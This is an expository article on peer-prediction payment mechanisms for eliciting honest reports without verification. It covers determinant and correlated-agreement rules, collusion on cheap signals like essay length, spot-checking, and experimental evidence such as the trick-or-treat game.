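The honest strategy has a determinant of 1, and no strategy can exceed this in absolute value. Each row of the strategy matrix is a list of probabilities, so as a vector it has length at most 1. The absolute value of the determinant is the volume of the box that these vectors span, which reaches 1 only if every vector has length 1 and all are at right angles. Each signal then always leads to a single report, and different signals lead to different reports. Only honest reporting and its relabellings satisfy this.

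A grader controls only the factor det(*F*). Honesty makes this factor as large as possible whatever the peer does, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Therefore, no joint behaviour pays more than honesty by everyone. The payer does not need to know the probabilities, and graders may disagree about them as long as they all think the tasks are alike.

The table shows the payments in the numerical example. Amounts can be compared only within a column, and the mutual-information column assumes an unlimited number of tasks.

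| Grader | Peer | Correlated agreement, fixed scores | Shannon mutual information | Determinant mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.195 | 0.079 | 0.0095 |
| Swaps 1 and 2 | Swaps 1 and 2 | 0.195 | 0.079 | 0.0095 |
| Honest | Swaps 1 and 2 | −0.195 | 0.079 | 0.0095 |
| Honest | Reads half, writes 1 on the rest | 0.098 | 0.028 | 0.0024 |
| Honest | Always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | Always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

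The next table lists the guarantees. It counts a mechanism as strongly truthful even if two graders who use different relabellings tie with honesty.

| Mechanism | Strongly truthful | Informed truthful | Dominantly truthful | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh, two positively correlated signals | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Correlated agreement, signs known | For some distributions | Yes | No | 3 |
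| Correlated agreement, signs estimated | For some distributions | Yes | Yes, but merged reports may tie | Infinitely many |
| Shannon mutual information | For most distributions | Yes | Yes | Infinitely many |
| Determinant mechanism | Yes, if det(*P*) is not zero | Yes, if det(*P*) is not zero | Yes, if det(*P*) is not zero | 2*C* |

Mechanisms that need infinitely many tasks for an exact guarantee have only an approximate one when the number of tasks is finite. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) also gives only an approximate guarantee, but the number of tasks required depends on how close the approximation must be, not on how many answers are possible.

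### When the peer has not read the essay

Making truthful reporting a dominant strategy does not remove the uninformative equilibrium. If the peer always reports 1, det(*G*) is zero and every strategy earns zero, so if reading takes any effort, not reading is strictly better. The same is true under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

Kong and Schoenebeck accept that no mechanism without verification can make someone work when that person expects nobody else to. They show that, under suitable measures of mutual information, each participant should make the effort and report honestly if the number of peers who do so exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher for participants who find the work harder.

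The number of honest peers a grader needs for reading to be worthwhile depends on how the other peers save effort. Suppose the payer scales up the determinant payments so that honest graders earn 0.195 per essay, and reading an essay takes effort worth 0.10. If some peers read every essay and the rest read none, just over half must read, the same share as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. But if every peer reads only some of the essays and writes 1 on the others, the grader's payment is proportional to the square of the share they read, so they must read about 72 per cent.

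The square also penalises graders who read only some of the essays. Even with an honest peer, someone who reads half of them earns a quarter of the full payment, or 0.049 per essay, slightly less than the 0.05 spent on reading. Reading everything nets 0.095 and reading nothing nets zero, so graders have reason to read either all the essays or none.

In the 2021 paper, Kong constructs a larger family of dominantly truthful mechanisms that work with finitely many tasks. These mechanisms measure the information in a pair of reports by the volume of the less informative distributions that processing one of the reports could produce. The payer can give some distributions more weight than others, and one choice of weights gives the determinant mechanism. In Kong's model, the best dominantly truthful way to reward effort is to pay a fixed amount if the reports are at least as informative as some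 threshold, and nothing otherwise. This rule needs infinitely many tasks, but mechanisms in the family can come close to it with finitely many, and the determinant mechanism may not be the best of them.

### Where the determinant guarantee fails

With fewer than 2*C* tasks, at least one set has fewer essays than grades, so its determinant is always zero and nobody earns anything. Payments are erratic even with the minimum number of tasks. With two grades and four essays, honest graders earn nothing about 92 per cent of the time. With five grades and ten essays, a set's determinant is zero unless each grader uses all five grades on its five essays. A grader who uses the grades equally often does so in about 4 per cent of sets, so fewer than two payments in a thousand can be nonzero.

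The determinant can also be zero when the reports are informative. Suppose every essay is either strong or weak, and graders' impressions are otherwise independent. The determinant of *P* is then zero on a three-grade scale, however accurate the graders are, because two kinds of essay cannot produce three linearly independent patterns of marks. A grader who reports "poor" and "fair" as one grade also earns nothing, although the reports still identify the good essays.

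Tasks must look alike before anyone performs them. Suppose half the essays come from an advanced class and half from a beginners' class, and the graders can tell which are which. If both graders report 1 for every advanced essay and 2 for every beginner's essay, without reading any, the determinant is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. They earn 0.0625, more than six times what they would earn by reporting truthfully.

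The tasks must also be independent of one another. Suppose the teacher sorts the essays so that each set contains only strong essays or only weak ones. If graders' impressions are independent given an essay's quality, their marks within a set are unrelated, and honest graders earn zero on average.

Kong's proof assumes that each grader uses the same strategy on every task. For rules such as correlated agreement, Shnayder and colleagues prove that this assumption loses no generality when tasks are randomly ordered, because varying the strategy across tasks earns the same on average as using the average strategy on every task. Their proof requires the expected payment to be linear in the frequencies of pairs of reports, so it does not cover the determinant payment, which is nonlinear.

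Suppose a peer grading four essays misreads which end of the scale is good, notices halfway and marks the last two correctly. The graders see the essays in different random orders, so the two misgraded essays fall into the same set a third of the time. One determinant then averages 0.195 and the other −0.195. The rest of the time, each set contains one misgraded essay and both determinants average zero. An honest grader therefore expects to lose 0.013, while one who always writes 1 loses nothing, so honesty is not a dominant strategy even with random ordering.

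### What a payer must know

Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) show in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* that whether any multi-task mechanism can make honesty a strict equilibrium depends on which signal distributions the payer can rule out. Their full characterisation covers only mechanisms that pay separately for each of a person's reports, so it excludes the determinant mechanism.

With two signals, a grader's belief about the peer is a single number, the probability that the peer will report a given answer. Each payment rule has a cut-off, and graders report that answer if their belief is above it. Output agreement's cut-off is always one half. It fails in the earlier example where one essay in eight looks bad, because a grader who sees a bad essay believes the peer will report "bad" with a probability of only 0.40. A payer with several tasks can adjust the cut-off to how often the peer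 reports "bad" overall. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule sets it at exactly that frequency, 0.125, so the grader reports honestly.

With more signals, the cut-off becomes a power diagram, which divides the possible beliefs into one region per signal using flat boundaries. Zheng and colleagues prove that honesty can be a strict equilibrium under this kind of mechanism if and only if two conditions hold. First, for every possible frequency of the peer's reports, some power diagram must put each signal's beliefs in the correct region. Second, the numbers that define the diagram must be a linear function of those frequencies, plus a constant.

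A simpler necessary condition applies to mechanisms of every kind. If the names of one grader's reports are erased from the joint distribution, the payer must still be able to work out which report was which. In the numerical example, the payer would see that one report occurs with the peer's 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.40 and 0.15, and the other with probabilities 0.15 and 0.30. Identifying which report was 1 is easy if the payer knows that the signals are positively correlated. If they might be negatively correlated, it is impossible, and no mechanism can make honesty strictly better than swapping the two reports. The determinant mechanism works for correlations in either direction, so it cannot avoid the tie between honesty and swapping.

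Zheng and colleagues also study payers who ask for beliefs instead of signals. Suppose two graders' signals are independent once an essay's true grade is fixed, and the payer is uncertain about the distribution. A mechanism that pays separately for each report then cannot elicit only the grade a grader expects on average. The payer has to ask for the probability of every grade, or for something equivalent.

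### Participants who care about more than their average pay

All of these guarantees concern average payments, so they assume that each extra unit of payment is worth the same to the participant. This assumption fails for a student who only wants to pass, or a worker who receives a bonus above some score. Zhang and colleagues examine correlated agreement with just two questions, each serving once as the bonus task and once as the penalty task. In the numerical example, an honest student gets the lowest possible score, −1, with probability 0.045, while a student who always writes 1 never gets it. If only the lowest score fails the course, a student who only wants to pass does better by always writing 1 without reading.

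The peer truth serum can fail at the other end of the scale, because it pays more for a match on 2, the rarer answer. If the peer is honest, an honest grader gets the higher amount with probability 0.30, while a grader who always writes 2 gets it with probability 0.45. The grader who always writes 2 earns less on average (1.00 instead of 1.39) but is more likely to win a bonus given only for the top score.

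Zhang and colleagues therefore propose stochastic-dominance truthfulness. It requires that, when the others are honest, an honest agent is at least as likely to reach any given score as they would be with any other strategy. Equivalently, when the others are honest, honesty is best for anyone who prefers higher scores, however much they value each increase. Despite its name, the property does not make honesty a dominant strategy, because it assumes honest peers. It also places no limit on what uninformative equilibria pay. Output agreement has the property in the numerical example, where "always 1" still pays the most.

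If the payer converts the score into a chance of winning a single prize, any mechanism with bounded payments that makes honesty an equilibrium can do so whatever the participants' attitudes to risk. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had suggested this conversion for participants who dislike risk. It works because there are only two outcomes, so everyone who wants the prize maximises the probability of winning it. The conversion would also keep honesty a dominant strategy in the determinant mechanism. With four essays, each member of an honest pair would win with probability 0.519, compared with 0.50 for each member of a pair who always write 1, so the prize would have to be large to make reading the essays worthwhile.

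A single lottery discards most of the information in a long series of answers. Zhang and colleagues measure the loss using sensitivity, the rate at which the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. For output agreement on 100 questions, the lottery reduces sensitivity to a tenth. Splitting the questions into groups and running a separate lottery for each group recovers part of the loss.

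For two signals, Zhang and colleagues offer a more sensitive alternative called enforced agreement. The payer decides in advance how many of a grader's marks will be 1s and how many 2s. The payer randomly changes any surplus, then counts how often the altered marks match the peer's original ones. A grader gains nothing by overusing the common answer, because the payer changes the extra marks. With two positively correlated signals, the mechanism has the stochastic-dominance property whatever numbers the payer chooses.

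Enforced agreement also lowers the pay for constant answers, although Zhang and colleagues analyse only the case where peers are honest. In the numerical example, suppose the payer requires fifty 1s and fifty 2s on 100 essays. Honest graders match about 67 per cent of the time. If both graders always write 1, exactly half of each grader's altered marks match. Always writing 1 is still an equilibrium, because a grader whose peer does this scores 50 per cent whatever they write.

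Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 workers who each answered 50 questions, using signal probabilities estimated from a real set of two-option labels. The payer gave a bonus to workers whose scores exceeded a threshold. With this bonus, enforced agreement produced a given level of effort at a lower cost than any other mechanism they tested, including those that paid in proportion to the score. The simulated workers chose their effort optimally, which real workers may not do.

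With three or more signals, enforced agreement has the stochastic-dominance property only under much narrower conditions, if at all. The property also does not cover tournaments, such as a course graded on a curve. Because graders' scores depend on one another, a strategy that lowers a grader's own score can still improve that grader's chance of finishing ahead. Zhang and colleagues leave designing mechanisms for tournaments to future work.

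## What if people can coordinate on something easier to observe than the answer?

The proofs behind correlated agreement and the determinant mechanism assume that each grader gets one signal per essay, an impression of its quality. But graders can also see an essay's length, title and number of spelling mistakes at a glance. Such a feature is an easy signal if everyone can observe it with little effort and the payer does not want it. Graders who all mark by the same easy signal agree on every essay and still give different essays different marks, so they pass the tests that catch constant answers.

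### Marking by length

Suppose half the essays are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and all graders write 1 for long essays and 2 for short ones. Two graders then always match on the same essay and match half the time on different essays. Their marks contain no information about quality, but correlated agreement pays them 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, compared with 0.195 for honest graders.

Unlike "always 1", marking by length is a strict equilibrium under correlated agreement. If the peer marks by length, a grader who reports quality honestly earns zero on average, because quality doesn't help predict the peer's mark. The habit can also spread, because once more than 28 per cent of peers mark by length, a grader earns more by doing the same, even if reading takes no effort.

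Requiring marks to vary does not stop graders from coordinating on something easier to observe than quality. One of the schemes in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (2016) works without a supervisor and penalises graders who disagree with their peers or whose marks vary too little. Graders who all mark by length would avoid both penalties.

The table applies the same plan to the mechanisms from earlier sections. Amounts are comparable only within a row.

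| Mechanism | Everyone reports quality | Everyone marks by length |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Peer prediction, quadratic score | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Peer truth serum, updated frequencies | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| Robust Bayesian truth serum | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.195 | 0.50 |
| Determinant mechanism | 0.0095 | 0.0625 |
| Bayesian truth serum, alpha 0.5 | 0.07 | 0 |
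| Disagreement Mechanism | 0.05 | 0 |

The Bayesian truth serum and the Disagreement Mechanism pay nothing for marking by length because everyone can see that an essay is long and correctly forecasts that all its marks will be 1. But they can reward marking by a feature that graders perceive slightly differently. Suppose half of the essays have a lively style, and each grader independently has a 90 per cent chance of judging an essay's style correctly. In a large group, marking by style earns an average information score of 0.146 under the Bayesian truth serum, slightly more than the 0.134 for marking honestly by quality.

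### Why the payer cannot tell which signal it is buying

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no universal mechanism can fully avoid this problem if its payments depend only on the participants' reports. A mechanism is universal if a payer can run it without knowing how signals are distributed and with any number of participants from three upwards.

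The first theorem is that for every universal mechanism, there is some setting in which honesty is not the equilibrium that pays everyone best. Suppose a mechanism has a truthful equilibrium for each of two signal distributions, A and B, and honest reports of A pay everyone at least as much as honest reports of B, and pay someone more. In a course where impressions of quality follow B and the essays' lengths follow A, marking by length then pays better than honesty. The payer sees only marks, so graders who mark by length receive exactly what honest graders would receive if quality followed A. If no such pair of distributions exists, honesty still doesn't beat marking by length, because either everyone earns the same from both or some people earn less by being honest.

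The second theorem also assumes that reading takes effort, and its proof is even shorter. If length and quality follow the same distribution, the two equilibria pay the same. Only honest graders make the effort to read, so every grader prefers the equilibrium in which nobody reads.

Both proofs require marking by length to be an equilibrium even when graders could also read the work. It is one if length and quality are unrelated, because reading the work then doesn't help a grader predict the marks of peers who mark by length.

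The theorems apply to output agreement, the peer truth serum, correlated agreement, the robust Bayesian truth serum and the designs by Radanovic and Faltings. The determinant mechanism came later but fits the definition. Gao and colleagues exclude the original peer prediction method and its variant with a penalty for unanimity, because the payer must know the probabilities. They also exclude the Bayesian truth serum, which needs an infinite number of people to guarantee a truthful equilibrium. The excluded mechanisms are not necessarily safe, because the argument with two identical distributions works just as well against a payer who knows exactly how quality is distributed. Marks based on length look the same to that payer as marks based on quality.

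These worst-case results show that every universal mechanism fails in some setting, but it need not fail in every course. Honesty can still pay best where impressions of quality agree more closely than any easily observed signal does, by enough to make up for the effort of reading.

### When the cheap signal is partly right

Features such as grammar are harder to exclude because they are related to quality. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) give an example in which an essay's writing and its quality are both good 40 per cent of the time, both bad 40 per cent of the time, and different the remaining 20 per cent. Graders who read for quality judge it correctly 70 per cent of the time, while graders who judge the writing, which is easier, are right 90 per cent of the time.

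With these probabilities, correlated agreement pays 0.08 if everyone reports quality and 0.32 if everyone marks by the writing. Honest reporting of quality is also not an equilibrium, because a grader's own impression of quality matches an honest peer's 58 per cent of the time, while a mark based on the writing matches it 59.6 per cent of the time. Even a grader who has already read the essay closely does better to mark by the writing.

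A mark based on the writing is right about quality 74 per cent of the time, and a careful reader's mark 70 per cent, so a payer who buys only one mark per essay might be content with graders who check the writing. Careful readers are more accurate when the payer takes the majority of nine marks. Their mistakes are independent, so the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. The majority of nine graders who check the writing is right only 80 per cent of the time, because the writing misleads all of them on one essay in five.

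### Spot checks

A payer who can verify a few answers can also use spot checks, which compare randomly chosen reports with a trusted evaluation. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes spot checks in a peer-grading system. A teaching assistant grades the chosen assignment with the same rubric as the students, then marks each student's review of it on a ten-point scale. The instructor decides how many assignments to check. Selection is random by default, but the instructor can choose to target, for example, high grades, and assistants can make extra checks where reviewers disagree.

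Gao and colleagues compare two ways of paying graders whose reports are not checked. One uses a peer-prediction mechanism, and the other pays them all the same flat amount, so that only the possibility of a check gives them a reason to read the work. The flat payment needs fewer checks, even though it ignores what the other graders wrote.

Gao and colleagues' comparison can be applied to the numerical example, though they don't do this calculation themselves. Suppose that reading an essay takes effort worth 0.02, and that the trusted grade is distributed like an honest peer's. The payer scores checked reports by the correlated agreement rule, using trusted grades in place of peers' reports. An honest grader then expects 0.195 from a check, and a grader who marks by length expects zero.

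Let *p* be the probability of a check and *W* the flat payment. In the design with the flat payment, reading is worthwhile if

0.195*p* + (1 − *p*)*W* − 0.02 ≥ (1 − *p*)*W*, so *p* ≥ 0.02 / 0.195 ≈ 0.10.

The other graders' behaviour doesn't appear in this formula, so at any higher rate honesty is a dominant strategy.

If the payer uses correlated agreement for unchecked reports, honest graders expect 0.195 whether or not a check takes place, which leaves 0.175 after the effort of reading. Graders who all mark by length earn nothing from checks and 0.50 otherwise. Honesty pays at least as much if

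0.175 ≥ 0.50(1 − *p*), so *p* ≥ 0.65.

The payer could instead try to stop marking by length from being an equilibrium. When the peers mark by length, unchecked honest reports earn nothing, so a grader who alone starts to read and report honestly earns 0.195*p* − 0.02. This exceeds the 0.50(1 − *p*) from marking by length only if the payer checks at least about 75 per cent of reports, more than six times as many as with the flat payment.

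Larger payments widen the gap between the two designs. If the payer multiplies all payments by ten, the design with the flat payment needs checks on only about 1 per cent of reports. The design with correlated agreement still needs checks on 61 per cent, because marking by length also becomes ten times as profitable.

The general theorem applies if it is an equilibrium for everyone to use the strategy that does best in a spot check without any effort, and if this equilibrium pays everyone at least as much as honesty when reading takes no effort and there are no checks. Peer prediction then never reduces the number of checks needed, however much effort reading takes. More exactly, the lowest checking rate at which honesty becomes the best-paid equilibrium with peer prediction is at least the lowest rate at which honesty becomes dominant with a flat payment.

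Gao and colleagues verify the condition for every universal mechanism they knew of. They assume that the easily observed signal is spread evenly over the possible grades, which graders could arrange by computing something from the essay's text. For mechanisms that ask for forecasts, they also assume a scoring rule that treats all answers alike.

The two designs have different goals, which accounts for much of the gap between them. In the example, correlated agreement makes honesty an equilibrium without any checks, since a grader with honest peers nets 0.175 by reading and earns nothing by marking by length. The checks are needed to make honesty pay better than coordination, so a payer who thinks the graders are unlikely to coordinate might reasonably do without them. Gao and colleagues also assume that the payer doesn't care about the size of the payments, which is plausible for course marks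 but not for wages. They report that a peer-grading system with flat payments for unchecked work performed well in a large class over three years.

Spot checks also work only if comparing marks with the trusted grade rewards careful reading. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, a mark based on the quality of the writing matches even a perfectly accurate grade 74 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a careful reader's mark. Checking marks against that grade one by one would therefore reward attention to grammar.

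### Choosing whom to check

The payer can reduce checking further by letting it depend on what graders report. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, consider a rule that pays a student 1 for matching the teaching assistant and nothing otherwise, including when there is no check. In the numerical example, reading raises the chance of a match by 0.15, from 0.55 to 0.70. With an effort cost of 0.02, honesty is dominant only if the uniform checking rate is at least 0.02 / 0.15 = 0.133.

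By their formulas, the assistant need only check a report of 1 with probability 0.092 and a report of 2 with probability 0.113. A match on the rarer mark then earns more on average, in the same proportion as under the peer truth serum. If three students grade each essay, the assistant has to grade about 11 per cent of essays instead of 13. The saving can be much larger when one grade is more common. In an example from Zarkoob and colleagues, the assistant's share falls from 50 to 18 per cent.

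The best policy sometimes ignores a trusted grade that the assistant has already produced. Always using it would check students who gave the common mark more often than necessary, and restoring the incentives would require more grading overall. Unlike a universal mechanism, this policy requires the payer to know the probabilities. The proof covers only two grades.

Another option is to prepare trusted answers in advance. In *Deep Bayesian Trust*, Goel and Faltings (2018) give tasks with known answers to only a few workers, then use those workers' reports to estimate everyone else's accuracy. Zarkoob and colleagues point out that this requires several tasks per worker and assumes that workers treat all their tasks the same way. Students grading assignments may also compare notes, notice which assignments they all received, and read only those.

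### Graders who check other graders

Even efficient spot checks become a burden in a large course. In *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2016) show that if a supervisor checks everyone directly, the number of checks must grow in proportion to the number of workers. They propose a tree with the supervisor at the top, in which each person does one task in common with each worker directly below them. Workers are penalized for disagreeing with the person above them on the shared task, and they don't know which task it is. The supervisor's workload stays the same however many layers there are.

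The top layer has to be accurate because the supervisor evaluates it. The next layer expects the layer above to be accurate, so it has the same reason to be accurate itself, and the same holds for each layer below. Marking by length is not an equilibrium because the top layer would lose by doing it.

Small errors do not accumulate down the hierarchy if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the payer wants every worker's error rate to stay below *e*, which must be under one half. Let *k* be the number of tasks per worker, and let *m* be the rate at which the effort per task rises as the error rate falls past *e*. A penalty of at least *km* / (1 − 2*e*) makes every worker meet the target in every equilibrium. For a target of 10 per cent, this threshold is only a quarter more than the penalty needed under a superior who never makes mistakes. The threshold is the same in every layer.

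Workers must know which layer they are in. If 1,000 graders each supervise ten others and nobody knows their own position, each has only a 1 per cent chance of being directly below the supervisor. If everyone else gives a constant answer, a grader is then safer giving that answer too. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that telling workers their layer is enough, without telling them who is above or below them.

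The guarantee requires a grader ten layers down to believe that everyone above is rational and believes the same of their own superiors. The tasks must also have a right answer, or at least a true value that errors can be measured against. Finally, careful reading must be the best way to predict the superior's mark, which it was not in the example where writing predicted it better.

### Paying for what cheaper signals leave out

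Kong and Schoenebeck do without trusted grades by paying separately for each level of expertise. Their central assumption is that someone who has made more effort also knows what people who made less effort believe. For example, a grader who has judged an essay's quality can say what someone who only skimmed it would think. Graders may therefore report several impressions, such as those of the essay's length, writing and quality.

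For each level, the payment is proportional to the mutual information between a grader's reports and a peer's report at that level, after subtracting what the peer's reports at levels that take less effort already reveal. Without this subtraction, a grader who looks only at length and writing provides 0.919 nats of information about a peer's three reports, and a grader who also judges quality provides 0.931. Hardly anyone would read closely for so small a difference. With it, a grader who reads for quality provides 0.0115 nats at the quality level, and one who doesn't provides 0.0041. The payer can then pay a high rate for that part alone.

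In the paper's example, two of the ten graders can judge quality with an effort of 5, and the other eight would need an effort of 10. The cheapest prices that work are close to zero for length, 0.56 per nat for writing and 424 per nat for quality. The two efficient graders earn just enough to cover their effort, and the others do best by staying out.

When graders do only a few tasks, the payer can apply the same idea by comparing essays that share easily observed signals. Suppose the bonus and penalty essays in the numerical example always have the same length. Graders who mark by length then match on both and earn zero, while honest graders still earn 0.195.

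This version requires everyone to know the ranking of the levels in advance. Another version learns the ranking from the reports, but its guarantee assumes an infinite number of tasks. Both require that the highest level be worth the effort for at least two graders and that graders expect their peers to report honestly.

Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that their central assumption fails if people collude on something seemingly irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. An honest expert would have no reason to know about it. The high price for quality makes such collusion very profitable. If everyone reported a feature of that letter as their judgement of quality, and the feature split the essays evenly, each would earn 0.693 × 424 = 294, nearly sixty times as much as an honest reader.

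### Subtracting a cheap signal the payer can collect

Sometimes the payer can obtain the easily observed signal without asking the participants. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) considers workers who copy their labels from a language model. The payer has a model label the same questions, then applies correlated agreement only between questions the model labeled the same way. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) similarly uses a commonly known synopsis for written reviews.

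To make honest grading more profitable than coordination, the payer needs an accurate record of whatever easily observed feature graders coordinate on. Suppose graders mark by a feature that splits the essays evenly, and the payer's record of it is right 90 per cent of the time. Two essays with the same recorded value still get different marks 18 per cent of the time, so coordination pays 0.18. That is slightly more than the 0.175 honest graders earn after subtracting 0.02 for the effort of reading.

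Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove an approximate guarantee against every form of cheating if the payer's labels capture nearly everything the workers' copied labels reveal about each other and about the truth. A weaker condition is enough against simple cheating, in which workers answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. It requires that, after subtracting what the payer's labels explain, two honest labels are more closely related than two copied labels or a copied label and an honest one.

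Tests of these conditions used five language models on 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. The stronger condition generally failed, because even two independent samples from one model had more in common than a third sample could account for. The weaker condition generally held when the payer used the same model as the cheaters, so a payer must guess which model people are copying from. The two largest models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are several generations old.

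To test whether the scores could identify cheats, Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some of the human labellers with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, guessed, or mostly gave the most common answer. On the chatbot comparisons, a randomly chosen original labeller outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85 per cent of the time with the subtraction, and 70 per cent of the time under ordinary correlated agreement, which omits it. In the least favourable tenth of the mixtures of labellers, these figures were at most 77 per cent and at most 43 per cent, the latter being worse than chance.

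## Do people and learning agents settle on uninformative reports?

A payer can't tell which equilibrium people will reach just from what each one pays. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser argued that people would probably settle on honesty, because they have few chances to communicate and many of them prefer to tell the truth. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested this in the first controlled online experiment with a peer-prediction mechanism. Hardly any of their groups settled on honesty, and many settled on constant answers. In several other experiments, similar payments seem to have made people more honest or more careful.

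### The trick-or-treat game

In the game, a group of children visits one of two houses, chosen with equal probability. Each child secretly receives one sweet. House A gives out M&M's 20 per cent of the time and house B 70 per cent, and otherwise the child gets gummy bears. A clown who cannot see the sweets asks the children what they received and pays them according to their claims. Whichever sweet a player gets, another player probably got the same kind, with probability 0.59 for M&M's and 0.66 for gummy bears. The instructions explicitly allowed players to claim either sweet.

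Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited 1,988 players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Players had to pass a quiz on the rules, then stayed in the same small group for 20 or 30 rounds. The payment table was always on the screen. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after every round. Everyone received $1.00 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

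In two of the designs, players were in groups of three, and the clown compared each player's claim with that of one randomly chosen peer. The "unequal" design paid more for matching on M&M's than on gummy bears. The "equal" design paid the same for both, which the researchers hoped would make it harder for players to settle on either candy.

| Player claims | Peer claims | Unequal | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
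| M&M's | M&M's | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| M&M's | Gummy bears | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gummy bears | M&M's | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gummy bears | Gummy bears | 1.20 | 1.50 |

Two more designs used groups of four and based each player's payment on the claims of all three peers. In the "dissent" design, a player whose peers all agree earns more by contradicting them, so unanimity is not an equilibrium. A split of three against one is an equilibrium, and it pays 1.50 to three players and 0.90 to the fourth. In the "low-pay" design, unanimity is an equilibrium but pays only 0.15, while honesty pays 0.50.

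| Peers claiming M&M's | Dissent: claim M&M's | Dissent: claim gummy bears | Low-pay: claim M&M's | Low-pay: claim gummy bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

As a control, 411 people played alone for a flat 0.90 per round, whatever they claimed.

### What the players did

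A single claim doesn't reveal a player's strategy, since someone who receives M&M's and claims M&M's may be honest or making the same claim every time. Gao, Mao and colleagues therefore fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each player follows an unseen strategy and may switch to another between rounds. A strategy is a pair of probabilities, that of claiming M&M's after receiving M&M's and that of claiming M&M's after receiving gummy bears. The researchers didn't specify the strategies in advance, but most of the four they estimated for each design were close to honesty or a constant claim. In the unequal design, for example, one strategy was (0.99, 0.04), which is almost perfect honesty, and another was (1.00, 0.99), which is "always M&M's". Players kept a strategy for about ten rounds on average.

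The researchers then worked out each player's most likely sequence of strategies and counted the games in which all the players' strategies formed an equilibrium.

| Design | Games | Honest equilibrium pays | Players actually earned | Uninformative equilibria by the end | Honest equilibrium by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 103 | 0.91 | 1.13 | All M&M's in about 46% of games | About 5% |
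| Equal | 104 | 0.98 | 1.05 | All gummy bears in 36% | Under 4% |
| Dissent | 103 | 0.90 | 0.87 | Three against one in under 5%, random claims in 11% | None |
| Low-pay | 103 | 0.50 | 0.57 | All M&M's in under 2% | None |

In the unequal design, the share of games in the "all M&M's" equilibrium rose from 8 per cent to about 46 per cent over the 20 rounds. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to claiming them. In the equal design, 32 per cent of players started out honest, compared with 16 per cent in the unequal design, but nearly all of those who later changed strategy switched to claiming gummy bears. Several said in the exit survey that they chose gummy bears because the other players were more likely to have received them.

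The four-player designs prevented unanimous claims but didn't produce honesty. In the dissent design, more than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because the table was too complicated for them to work out what to do. In the low-pay design, 26 per cent of players were always claiming M&M's by the end, although few whole groups did. Between 16 and 20 per cent of players in these two designs were honest throughout, too few to form an honest group.

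In the control, two thirds of the players were honest throughout the game, though they had nothing to gain from it. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that honesty took the least effort when pay was flat, and that a payment table prompts people to look for a better strategy. They conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategic play. However, players in the control also had no partners and saw nobody else's claims, so some of the difference may come from that rather than from the payments.

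### Experiments in which payments improved the answers

In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) had online workers analyse content under various social and financial incentives. The slides for *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* list fourteen schemes, including appeals to do the right thing, rewards for accuracy, fines for disagreement and the Bayesian truth serum. The researchers named the serum and the fine for disagreement as the two clear front-runners, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). The fine is a form of output agreement, so workers could in principle have avoided it by all giving the same answer. The result for the serum has more to do with how the serum was described than with its payment formula, since Gao, Mao and colleagues classify the study as one that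 used the serum without evaluating it.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. More admitted to these practices when the Bayesian truth serum determined their reward than in a control group. This is evidence that the serum made answers more honest if psychologists who lie about such practices nearly always lie by denying them.

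*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) used questions for which the researchers knew the overall distribution of honest answers, but not each person's honest answer. The serum brought the answers measurably closer to that distribution. It also changed the answers in a marketing survey where nobody knew the honest distribution, but that change alone doesn't show that the answers became more honest.

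The peer truth serum pays more for matching on rarer answers. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Jurca and colleagues (2014) tested it on Mechanical Turk, using tasks where workers share a bias, so that taking the majority answer doesn't help. They report that it corrected the biases and raised accuracy by up to 80 per cent.

The most detailed evidence in favour of such payments comes from *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025). In peer betting, the payer announces the expected share of "yes" answers. People who answer "yes" earn the actual share minus the expected share, and people who answer "no" earn the reverse. In the numerical example, a grader who saw 1 expects 0.727 − 0.55 = 0.177 from reporting it, and one who saw 2 expects 0.55 − 0.333 = 0.217. On average, a grader expects 0.195, the same as under Dasgupta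 and Ghosh's rule.

If everyone gives the same answer, the payer cancels all the bets and no one earns anything. But if 95 of 100 graders always report 1 and the other five report 2, the 95 earn 0.40 each, about twice as much as honest graders.

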